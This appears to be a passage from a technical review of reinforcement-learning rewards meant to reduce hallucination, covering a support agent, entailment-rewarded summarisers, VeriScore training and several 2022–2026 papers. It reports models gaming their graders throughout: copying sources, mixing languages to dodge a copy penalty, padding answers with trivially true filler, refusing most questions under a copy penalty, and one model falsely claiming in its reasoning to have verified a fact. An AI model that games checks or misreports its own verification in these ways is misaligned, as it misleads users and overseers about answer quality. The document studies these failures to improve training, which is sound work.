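Agents trained with either coverage reward gave more flagged answers than the untrained model, and neither clearly matched intent better. This is stronger evidence against rewarding coverage alone than the correlations from medical rubrics, because here only the reward differed. It doesn't show that individual claims became less reliable, because the flag applies to a whole answer.

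Adding the unverified claims to the targets raised the flagged share by about six points, both with coverage alone and with F1. It also raised intent match, by 2.6 and 4.3 points respectively. The claims that the agent could not support were often part of what made the operators' replies helpful. For example, if a customer asks when her bonus will arrive, a reply that gives a date addresses her question even if the agent had no way of knowing the date.

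Deleting the unsupported claims from the operators' replies does not solve the problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewrote the replies without those claims and trained the model to imitate the result. Its intent match was only 55.2%, and GPT-5.5 still flagged 23.7% of its answers. The researchers suspect that the deleted claims were sometimes needed to resolve the request.

Rewarding precision alone has the opposite weakness, since the agent can avoid unsupported claims by skipping part of the question or handing the customer to an operator. The researchers therefore capped the precision score at 0.6 for replies with no factual claims, but the agent trained on precision alone still had the lowest intent match in the table.

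Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found the same trade-off on more general questions with two smaller models. Their coverage reward used a rubric of required and optional points for each question. Their grounding reward was 1 if every factual sentence had support and 0 otherwise. The combined reward was the average of the two. In the table, "grounded" is the share of answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and coverage is a score from 0 to 1.

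| Training reward | Qwen3-4B: grounded | Qwen3-4B: coverage | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: grounded | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 20.6% | 0.364 |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 51.2% | 0.163 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 14.9% | 0.528 |
| Average of both | 25.8% | 0.480 | 49.9% | 0.457 |

Rewarding coverage alone raised the number of factual sentences in Qwen's answers from 16 to 36, while rewarding grounding alone cut it to about 12. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, the grounding reward shortened answers so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The averaged reward improved both measures for both models, but the DeepSeek model kept nearly all of the grounding gain, while Qwen kept less than a quarter.

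Evaluations that measure only precision, like the reward, don't account for what a response leaves out. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) scored models on topics with a complete list of relevant facts. The most precise frontier model covered only 46% of those facts, and the ranking of the models changed when coverage was included in the score.

The conflict between precision and coverage is much milder when the policy can see all the evidence. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The target claims came from the conversation, so the policy could see the basis for every one. Training on F1 raised precision from 84.4% to 89.9% and coverage from 64.6% to 69.2%. When GPT-5 compared the trained and untrained models' notes on another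 dataset, it preferred the trained model's for completeness but rated the two about equal on factuality.

The support agent had to find its evidence before answering. In early runs with F1, it almost stopped searching the company's documents and answered from memorised patterns instead.

### Making support count for more

To counter this, Stoianov and colleagues added a bonus of 0.2*pq* to the F1 score, where *q* is the share of the relevant document sections that the agent retrieved. Multiplying by *p* reduces the bonus when the agent retrieves the right section but makes unsupported claims. They capped the total at 1. The flagged share fell from 32.5% to 26.7%, but intent match also fell, from 68.3% to 60.2%.

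Doubling the bonus to 0.4*pq* pushed the flagged share back up to 30.7%. The cap on the reward may explain this. If an agent finds every relevant section and its answer has a precision of 0.9, the larger bonus is worth 0.36. The answer then reaches the maximum reward with an F1 score of only 0.64, compared with 0.82 under the smaller bonus. Beyond that point, the policy gains nothing by improving the answer.

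The next addition to the reward was a penalty for breaking the company's rules. For example, an agent talking to an invited friend might find the size of the inviter's bonus in its records and state it accurately. The records fully support that statement, but the rules forbid disclosing it. A grader scored compliance with the rules from 0 to 1, and violations reduced the reward by up to 60%. Because the flag also counts rule violations, the penalty directly lowered the flagged share, to 17.2%.

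The F1 score itself had a weakness. Suppose an answer states one of ten target claims, so its coverage is 0.1, and only half of its own claims have support. Its F1 score is 0.17. If the policy removes every unsupported claim, the score rises only to 0.18, so it has almost no reason to do so. The researchers replaced F1 with a formula that puts precision first:

core reward = *p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*)

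The same correction now doubles the score, from 0.185 to 0.37. The two formulas compare as follows:

| Answer | F1 | Core reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported, covers nothing on the list | 0 | 0.30 |
| Fully supported, covers half the list | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Half supported, covers the whole list | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Unsupported, covers the whole list | 0 | 0 |

F1 penalises missing and unsupported information equally, while the core reward penalises unsupported information more. The core reward also gives 0.3 to a well-supported answer that includes none of the operator's points. This makes sense if the operator relied on information the agent lacked, but it could also reward an answer that avoids the question.

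The final reward limits that risk by lowering *c* when an answer doesn't address the customer's need. It also replaces the overall rulebook score with ten specific checks. To write them, the researchers collected staff comments on 674 of the agent's answers and kept the checks that the agent failed clearly more often than human operators did. The checks cover errors such as disclosing restricted information or giving a misleading explanation of a delay, whereas the medical rubrics mostly listed things to include. The reward is then:

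reward = min(1, *p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*) + 0.2*pq*) × (1 − 0.6*v*)

where *v* measures the severity of the violations from 0 to 1. The deployed version also penalises very long or malformed output.

| Reward | Flagged answers | Intent match | Replies that were answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| With retrieval bonus | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| With rulebook penalty as well | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
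| Core reward in place of F1 | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Specific checks in place of rulebook score | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| With penalty for long or malformed output (final) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Changing the core formula reduced the flagged share by about five points without reducing intent match. Adding the specific checks then improved all three measures. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because the checks target rule violations and missed requests, which the evaluation also counts. The researchers also used the same 500 conversations to compare the rewards and choose between checkpoints, so these figures may overstate the gains.

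GPT-5.5 provided both the training scores and the evaluation, so the agent may have learned GPT-5.5's preferences. To check, the researchers had three other models compare the final agent with one trained to imitate GPT-5.5's handling of support conversations. The judges flagged between 1.5% and 9.5% of the final agent's answers, so the absolute rate depends heavily on the judge. All four judges, including GPT-5.5, flagged the final agent less often than the imitation-trained one.

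The researchers also compared GPT-5.5's flags with the judgments of support-quality staff on 1,025 answers. At least one staff member had found an error in 83% of the answers GPT-5.5 flagged, and GPT-5.5 flagged 74% of the answers in which staff had found an error. Staff could see fuller customer records and applied different criteria. Of the 291 disagreements, 67 were over unsupported but harmless additions, so the measure can overstate hallucination. Another 103 were real errors that GPT-5.5 had missed.

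Rewarding support reduced statements from outside the evidence more than it reduced distortions of the evidence. GPT-5.5 found outside statements in 6.0% of the imitation-trained agent's answers and 0.8% of the final agent's, while distortions fell from 10.2% to 8.0%. In an example of distortion that the researchers constructed, an agent reads that a status update takes up to 96 hours and tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours.

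### Trials with customers

The researchers then tested several agents on live traffic for nine days, with 19,118 customers. They measured automation, the share of conversations that closed without a human operator. The existing bot, which followed a fixed decision tree, automated 63.3%.

One agent learned from a reward meant to capture helpfulness more directly. Instead of coverage, this reward combined similarity to templates based on operators' replies (70%) with a score for meeting the customer's need (30%). In an offline comparison, GPT-5.5 judged that this agent's answers followed the templates better than the final agent's in 74.2% of non-tied votes.

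| Agent | Flagged answers (offline) | Intent match (offline) | Automation (live) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Operator-style reward | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% |

The final agent automated the most conversations of the three, despite having the lowest intent match. Sounding like an operator didn't increase automation either. Accuracy may partly explain the results, since automation rose as the flagged share fell, but GPT-5.5 doesn't fit that pattern. It automated 85.2% of conversations, even though about twice as many of its offline answers were flagged as the final agent's. The final agent's higher answer rate may also have contributed. It answered in 88.9% of the offline conversations, compared with 60.2% for the imitation-trained agent, which more often returned the customer to general support.

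In a second, eight-day trial of about 35,000 conversations, the final agent raised automation from 63.3% to 80.8%. Automation alone could reward an agent for confidently giving wrong answers, because customers who believe a wrong answer also end the conversation. Other results suggest this was uncommon. Staff found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 reviewed conversation segments, and the share of customers who contacted support again within 24 hours fell from 25.6% to 21.9%. Average satisfaction was slightly lower, at 4.38 compared with 4.45, but not statistically significantly so. Less serious errors remained fairly common, and after deployment staff recorded an error of some kind in 12% of 13,615 consultations.

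The second trial compared complete systems. The new agent had revised documents and better tools as well as a different reward, so the trial doesn't show how much of the 17.5-point gain came from the reward. All the results come from one model answering questions about one company's referral programme, most of which can be answered from written rules and customer records.

The best evidence on unsupported claims comes from the first trial, where staff reviewed 800 conversations per agent without knowing which agent had written the replies. They checked the facts in each answer against the documents and records the agent had retrieved. Unsupported claims appeared in 5.0% of the imitation-trained agent's answers and 0.6% of the final agent's.

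## Summaries and sourced answers rewarded for agreeing with a document

The support agent lost reward for statements that its retrieved evidence did not support, but this penalty was only one part of the reward formula. Other researchers have based most or all of the reward on whether a source supports the response. A source-entailment reward checks only whether a given document entails the response. It needs no list of required points and no reference answer, so a developer can use it with any document that a policy is meant to summarise or answer from.

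### News summaries scored by an entailment model

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained T5, an older Google language model, to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. Their main dataset, XSum, treats each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the source. The opening sentence often contains a name or number that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and earlier research had found that the source entails only about 20% of these summaries. A model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details.

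The researchers first trained T5 to imitate the summaries anyway, then used reinforcement learning to correct it. The grader was an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, which reads the article and the summary and outputs 1 if the article entails the summary and 0 if it doesn't. The reward combined the probability of a 1 with a KL penalty:

reward = (1 − α) × log P(article entails summary) + α × log(P(summary) under the starting model ÷ P(summary) under the policy)

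The logarithm heavily penalizes clear failures. A summary with an entailment probability of 0.9 loses about 0.1 before weighting, while one with a probability of 0.01 loses 4.6. A smaller α gives the entailment model more influence and lets the policy move further from its starting point.

Roit and colleagues compared two settings, which also differed in how randomly the policy chose its words. Human raters then judged 100 summaries from each model. For each one, they answered yes or no to whether the article supported everything in it, whether it conveyed the important information, and whether it was concise.

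| Model | Entailed, according to the grader | Fully supported, according to people | Important information | Concise | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Trained with α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Trained with α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

Human raters found about as large an improvement as the entailment model did, but they were much stricter throughout. Training against a grader can't remove errors the grader doesn't detect, and the raters rejected more than 40% of the best policy's summaries even though the entailment model accepted nearly all of them.

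The policy improved partly by including less detail. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classification by the entailment model changed during training, usually from not entailed to entailed. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or a reason. In another 13, it had made a detail vaguer, for example by writing that astronauts "returned to Earth" rather than "landed in Florida". Raters still judged the shorter summaries better at conveying the important information, so readers seem to have lost little. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the references.

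Copying hardly increased. The starting model already wrote single sentences in its own words, and the KL penalty probably helped to preserve that habit.

### How a policy learned to copy instead of write

Longer answers give a policy more opportunities to copy. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied policies that answer a question in several sentences, given a few retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that the passages supported, according to a 7-billion-parameter checking model.

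They counted a sentence as copied if at least half its words fell within word-for-word matches of five words or more with the passages, and as self-written otherwise. The reward then splits into two parts:

reward = *s* + *ρ* × (*k* − *s*)

Here *s* is the share of self-written sentences that the checker accepts, *k* is the share of copied sentences that it accepts, and *ρ* is the share of the answer's sentences that are copied. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B had an *s* of about 0.85 and a *k* of about 0.96 on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. At those rates, an answer with no copied sentences would receive an average reward of 0.85, a half-copied answer 0.90, and a fully copied one 0.96. The policy can therefore raise its reward by copying more, without making its own sentences more reliable.

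Self-written sentences were unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the dataset. Human annotators had found the same pattern in an existing collection of answers, with errors in 12.2% of self-written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so a checker bias towards familiar wording can't fully explain the difference. Copying is a safer way to stay within the source, but it doesn't teach a model to combine or explain what the source contains.

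Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, first with the reward alone and then with two common defences. These were a KL penalty and a small deduction for copied text, just enough to cancel the advantage of copying. In the table, "empty" sentences are ones the model wrote itself that the checker accepts on the basis of the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column gives the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the response.

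| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Reference answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Without a defence, the policy's answers shrank to about 14 words, most of them copied. They contained far fewer of the reference answers, even though the reward was nearly perfect.

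The KL penalty kept the amount of copying at its original level, but the policy refused more often and wrote sentences with less content. A stronger penalty wouldn't solve this, because raising β, the penalty's weight, reduces the gain in reward along with these shortcuts.

The copy penalty sharply reduced copying, but the policy now declined to answer most questions. The checker apparently marked most of these refusals as supported, since the average reward stayed at 92.0.

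Copying also increased under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair, in this case the better-supported one. Copied text rose to 53.4%, and to 44.9% even when the two answers in each pair contained similar amounts of it. The problem therefore doesn't depend on GRPO, though GRPO makes it worse by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 75.5% of the supported, non-empty sentences that the models wrote themselves, but also 72.0% of the copied sentences and 58.8% of the empty ones. These percentages exclude sentences whose probability GRPO would not have changed.

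### Paying only for self-written sentences

Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A copied sentence gets 0, and so does an empty one. For any other sentence, the credit depends on the probability *p* that the passages support it, according to the checker:

credit = 1 − ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5 if *p* is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

A sentence with a *p* of 0.75 gets a credit of 0.58, and one with 0.95 gets 0.93. The method then compares each sentence's credit with the average for all sentences in the eight answers to the same question. In an example from the paper, an answer has one copied sentence, one empty sentence and one supported sentence of its own. Ordinary GRPO gave all three an advantage of +0.5, while the new method gave the supported sentence +1.0 and the other two −1.0.

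The researchers trained four models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five question sets, three of them not used in training. A judge from a different model family measured the share of self-written sentences that the passages didn't support. At the median, this share fell by 38%, while the number of supported self-written sentences per answer rose by 46%. In every comparison, copying, empty sentences and refusals were less common than in the untrained models.

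Some of the other rewards led to even lower error rates, though with a major drawback. For Qwen3.5-4B, the support reward with a KL penalty cut the average error rate to 3.1%, compared with 5.4% under the new method, but the resulting policy declined 44% of questions.

Human annotators found a smaller improvement than the judge did. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the judge put the share of unsupported sentences at 27.9% before training and 17.4% after. The annotators, who read answers to 250 of these questions, put it at 33.2% and 24.8%. The same judge and a second model also compared whole answers, and both rated the models trained with the new method about equal to the untrained ones. The other trained policies all did worse, but a rating of about equal shows no clear gain for readers. In a small comparison of 75 pairs, annotators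 preferred the new method's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, with the rest tied.

The copy test misses close paraphrases, which it counts as self-written. When Pham and colleagues divided the untrained models' own sentences into thirds by similarity to the passages, the checker accepted 91.4% of the most similar third and 74.8% of the least similar. A policy could exploit this by changing a few words in each copied sentence. The trained models didn't do so in these experiments, and they wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained models in 17 of 20 comparisons, but longer training might have a different effect.

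The method also discourages refusals. They typically earn no credit, so the trained models answered more questions whose answers weren't in the passages. On those questions, the judge preferred the untrained model's refusals. The right amount of copying also depends on the use. Pham and colleagues accept that the plain support reward is suitable for an application meant to produce verbatim quotations.

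### Patching the reward, or hiding the answer from the grader

Developers at the Chinese company Ant Group ran into the copying problem while training a model for insurance. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, based their reward on HHEM, a model that tests whether a source entails a summary. They describe four versions:

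1. A penalty for unsupported content. The policy began copying its prompt word for word.
2. An added penalty for overlapping strings of words. The policy mixed Chinese and English, which broke up the matching strings.
3. An added requirement to use one language consistently. The policy fell into repetitive sentence patterns.
4. An added penalty for repetition, which became the final version.

Mixing languages got around the penalty for copying, not the entailment model, because the text presumably kept enough of the source's meaning to pass the entailment check. The final 32-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 0.6% on HHEM's benchmark, compared with 2.8% for the Qwen model it started from. Since HHEM also supplied the reward, the policy may partly have learned what HHEM accepts. Zhu and colleagues don't report separate results for the four versions, so the effect of each patch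 on accuracy is unknown.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, address a different weakness. A grader that reads an answer alongside the documents may be inclined to confirm what the answer states. Their method hides the answer from it:

1. The policy answers a question using the retrieved documents.
2. The same model, under different instructions, turns each important number in the answer into a question.
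3. The model answers those questions from the documents alone, several times over, and the most common reply to each becomes the reference.

The reward is 0 if every number matches its reference and −1 otherwise. Training updates the model both as the writer of answers and as the checker.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of responses that a larger model judged fully supported on the FACTS Grounding benchmark rose from 57.1% to between 80.1% and 85.2%, depending on the training data. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues chose the version of each model that scored best on average across their evaluation benchmarks. They also tried a reward proportional to the share of wrong numbers, which averaged 55.5% across tests of grounding and question answering, compared with 61.3% for the all-or-nothing reward.

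The check covers only numbers. In one of the paper's examples, the policy's answer describes an unusual form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe. All five questions the model wrote about the answer concern percentages of patients. The answer also links the disease to eating soursop, a tropical fruit, but no question tests this claim because it contains no number. The documents do discuss soursop, but the check would also have missed an invented link to another fruit.

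The average number of questions also fell during training, since fewer questions mean fewer chances of a mismatch. Li and colleagues largely stopped the decline by instructing the model to write at least three questions. The same model also fills both roles, so if it misreads a document the same way each time, the two readings agree and the answer earns full reward.

A third design still has a grader judge the answer, but gives other rewards only if the grader finds no unsupported claims. In Yu, Jiang and colleagues' *HARPO* (2026), a reward model marks the unsupported passages in a response, and the policy loses reward in proportion to their length. If there are none, the policy earns 1 plus a score for writing quality, so good writing can't make up for an unsupported passage that the reward model marks.

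Qwen3-4B's reported hallucination rate on one question-answering test fell from 3.3% to 1.0%. But the reward model also judged this test, and on other questions it had missed 35% of the answers that humans labelled as containing unsupported content. Part of the reported fall could therefore come from Qwen3-4B learning to phrase errors in ways the reward model misses.

### Faithful to a document that is wrong

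Even a perfect entailment check would reward a policy for repeating a document's errors. When the web page misprints the release year of *Inception* as 2012, a policy that repeats the misprint earns full reward, while one that gives the correct year, 2010, earns nothing. If the training documents contain many such errors, the policy learns to repeat them even when it would otherwise have given the correct answer.

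Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, recognised this limit early. They built GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that answers questions from Google Search results and supports its answers with verbatim quotations. Its reward came from human preferences and ratings rather than an entailment model. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. In evaluations, people rated GopherCite's answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set asking for explanations.

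GopherCite did worse on questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. In an example from the researchers' blog post, *GopherCite* (2022), it was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Annotators marked the answer as plausible and supported, but not true. Menick and colleagues concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". Their instructions had told raters not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false, a safeguard that a pure entailment test lacks.

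In practice, a true statement sometimes earns reward even though the document doesn't contain it. One of the summaries in Roit and colleagues' study called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The researchers accept that the title was correct but count it as an error, since a summary shouldn't add to its source. The entailment model nevertheless accepted most of the summaries with small additions of this kind, and Roit and colleagues suspect that what it had learned in its own training influenced its judgments. A grader that had learned a common misconception could accept that in the same way.

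Better support also doesn't necessarily bring more correct answers. Authored-Sentence Credit substantially reduced unsupported statements, but for all four models, the share of ASQA's reference answers that appeared in the responses stayed within one percentage point of the untrained model's. That share counts only correct answers that appear, so it doesn't measure whether false ones became rarer.

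Defenders of source-entailment rewards can reply that agreement with the document is the goal of many tasks. Someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the article says. If the policy silently replaced 2012 with 2010, an editor checking the page for mistakes would miss one. A bank's support agent should give the waiting time in the bank's rules. If the rules are out of date, the bank should correct them rather than rely on the model to guess. A quotation also lets readers judge the source. For example, anyone who sees that "wings" comes from an advertising slogan knows not to take it literally.

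This reply is convincing when the user's question is about the document, or when someone responsible has vouched for its contents. It is much weaker when the user asks about the world and the system picks the source. GopherCite relied on the pages Google Search returned without checking whether they were trustworthy. Roit and colleagues warn that automatic summaries can amplify misinformation when the input is unreliable.

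A policy could often be both truthful and faithful to its source by naming the source. "According to this page, *Inception* came out in 2012" is faithful to the page, and it is true even though the date is wrong. But an entailment check would normally accept the bare statement too, so the reward does not favor adding the attribution. Menick and colleagues suggested another remedy, letting the model ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true in the world of a Red Bull advertisement.

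## Long answers checked claim by claim against web search

Most questions that people ask a language model don't come with a document to check the answer against, so the grader has to find its own sources. VeriScore does this by splitting the answer into claims and searching the web for each one. Chen and colleagues at Meta turned this method into a training reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first posted in August 2025 and revised in July 2026.

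The method was meant to fix a weakness of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers had trained these models mainly on mathematics and code. On six sets of factual questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% factual precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. For another pair of models, the gap was 13 points.

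The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered from memory without a search tool, which only the grader had. Training used 7,000 questions written by a larger model, such as how credit card interest is calculated. For 3,000 of them, the prompt included two worked examples whose reasoning includes doubts about a detail and whose answers omit it. The policy wrote ten answers to each question and was then trained to imitate the one with the highest precision. Reinforcement learning with GRPO used the other 4,000 questions, with four answers per question.

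### What the reward pays for

The reward has three terms:

reward = *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *W*

*F* is the number of supported claims in the answer and *T* is the total number of claims. *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The first term alone would be a retrieval-verified reward, and including the judge's preference makes the formula a hybrid.

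VeriScore ignores advice and opinions, so they affect neither *F* nor *T*.

The researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. This small change also affects which answers score well:

| Supported claims | All claims | Precision | First term of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 9 | 10 | 90% | 0.82 |
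| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.91 |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 0.98 |

An answer with one correct fact scores much lower than an answer with nine correct facts and one error. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the formula therefore gives higher scores to answers with more claims at the same precision, even without the logarithmic bonus.

The same term also determines when a guess is worthwhile. If the policy adds a claim with probability *p* of being supported, the score changes from *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) to an expected (*F* + *p*) ÷ (*T* + 2). This is an increase whenever *p* is greater than the answer's current score, *F* ÷ (*T* + 1). If 9 of 10 claims are supported, *p* has to be above about 82%. If the answer has no claims, any guess with a nonzero chance of being supported raises the expected score. An answer that only says "I don't know" scores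 0 on this term, the same as an answer in which every claim is false.

The other two terms are small. The main model used μ = 0.1, so for an answer with 40 claims, winning the judge's comparison adds about as much reward as replacing four unsupported claims with supported ones. It used λ = 0, so it received no logarithmic bonus. In the experiments with λ = 0.01, going from 25 to 50 supported claims raises that bonus by less than 0.01.

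The judge is the starting model. It writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether that answer or the policy's is better. Its instructions are not to verify facts or let length influence the decision. Only VeriScore checks facts, so a fluent answer with false claims can still win the comparison, but those claims lower the first term of the reward.

### True statements that don't answer the question

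The researchers added the judge because of early experiments. When they asked one model "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law but never mentioned Wildes's defense of John Lennon against deportation, for which he is best known.

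Suppose that answer contained one supported claim about Wildes and 30 about the law. Its first term would be 31 ÷ 32, or 0.97. If the model had stopped after honestly admitting that it knew little more, the term would have been 0.5, so the increase came from the padding. Claims about a broad, well-documented subject are very likely to be supported, so adding them nearly always increases the reward.

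Earlier work had described the same weakness in factual precision. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. With Meta's formula, one copy would score 0.5 and ten would score 0.91, provided the claim extractor kept the duplicates. *Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique. The Meta researchers instead left the counting unchanged and relied on the judge to penalise irrelevant answers.

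They tested each part of the reward by training with different combinations of parts. The figures below are averages over the six question sets. The win rate is the share of the trained model's answers that GPT-4o, which was not used in training, preferred to the starting model's.

| Training reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
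| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, the policy made fewer than half as many unsupported claims as the starting model, and more supported ones. With the medical rubrics, by contrast, the number of incorrect claims rose during training. But GPT-4o chose the starting model's answers over the policy's more often than not, which suggests that some of the new facts were irrelevant.

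Adding the detail bonus raised precision to 74.5%, although rewarding the policy for saying more should have lowered it. The win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers looked at the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less pertinent to the question. Supported claims increased by about eight per answer while unsupported claims stayed at around ten, so precision seems to have risen because the policy added correct claims, not because it made fewer errors.

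The relevance bonus raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. When the researchers then increased the detail bonus to λ = 0.1, the win rate fell below 50% again. The table gives one result for each reward and doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A bonus of 0.1 can't fix every case. If the short, honest answer about Wildes won the judge's comparison, its score would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, still far below 0.97. The bonus can change the order only of answers whose first terms are within 0.1 of each other. That may often be enough under GRPO, because the policy's answers to the same question tend to be similar, but it gives little protection once a policy has learned a way to pad that scores much higher.

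Chen, Asai and colleagues, a different group, found the same tendency when they trained Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward. The average share of incorrect claims on two sets of long-form questions fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. They found that a model trained this way can gain reward from irrelevant facts or from high-level statements that are trivially true, and they argue that graded scores are easier to exploit than all-or-nothing ones.

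Amatya and colleagues measured the problem directly by asking a language model whether each supported claim was relevant to the question, and they call supported but irrelevant claims "filler". In biographies, the Meta reward rose with the number of filler claims, even with the relevance term included, because the first term outweighed it. Their own policy trained on this reward produced filler in 36% of its biographies. This was no worse than the other long-answer methods they tested, which ranged up to about 46%. Their short training run therefore doesn't show that the policy had learned to produce more filler, even though filler raised the reward.

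Removing irrelevant claims from the count can change which model scores higher. On general factual questions, this trained policy's precision was 62.4% before the filter, compared with 61.8% for the untrained model. After the filter, the figures were 47.1% and 49.1%. Neither difference between the models was statistically significant.

### Imitation and preference training on the same scores

Much of Meta's gain comes from the supervised stage. Training the policy to imitate its own most precise answers raised its average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% before any reinforcement learning. It also reduced the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5, while the win rate stayed close to 50%.

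The researchers then compared GRPO with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. For each question they sampled ten answers and, among pairs within 10% of each other in length, chose the one with the largest difference in precision. Without the length limit, the policy might learn only to shorten its answers, because the more precise answer is usually shorter. After DPO, precision was 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's 68.1%, and answers contained 25.7 supported claims, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

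Most of the 16.6-point difference in win rate between GRPO and DPO, about 11 points, came from adding the relevance bonus to GRPO's reward. The DPO pairs were chosen for precision alone, so the fairer comparison is with the GRPO run rewarded for precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. The remaining six points could be due to GRPO training on fresh answers, since DPO used a fixed set collected beforehand.

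In one example from the paper, the starting model and the main trained model were asked about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. The starting model named a founder, gave an exact founding date in 1738, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model gave the founding year as 1736 and left out the founder. It dropped the starting model's invented figure for annual emergency visits and added the hospital's street address. But some of its sentences, such as one saying the hospital offers a wide range of medical specialties, would fit almost any large hospital.

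In its reasoning, the trained model also wrote that the address should be correct "as I've verified it before", though it had no way to look anything up. VeriScore checks only the final answer, so the reward doesn't penalise false statements in the chain of thought, including false claims about having checked facts.

### The cost of checking every claim

The original VeriScore takes about two minutes to grade an answer because it works mostly in sequence. That is acceptable for evaluating a finished model but too slow for training, which requires thousands of scores. The Meta version instead extracts claims from all the sentences at once, runs the searches simultaneously, and checks all the claims in one batch.

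This cut the checking time to less than five seconds per answer, but it required a separate cluster of 32 H100 graphics processors running eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B. Training the 8-billion-parameter policy and generating its answers took another 40 processors.

Running VeriScore's checks in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the number of tokens (word fragments) processed or searches run. In separate measurements, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recorded 234.5 seconds in sequence and 10.9 seconds in parallel, with more than 330,000 tokens and about 33 searches either way. At one search per claim and roughly 40 claims per answer, Meta's 4,000 questions with four answers each would have needed about 640,000 searches.

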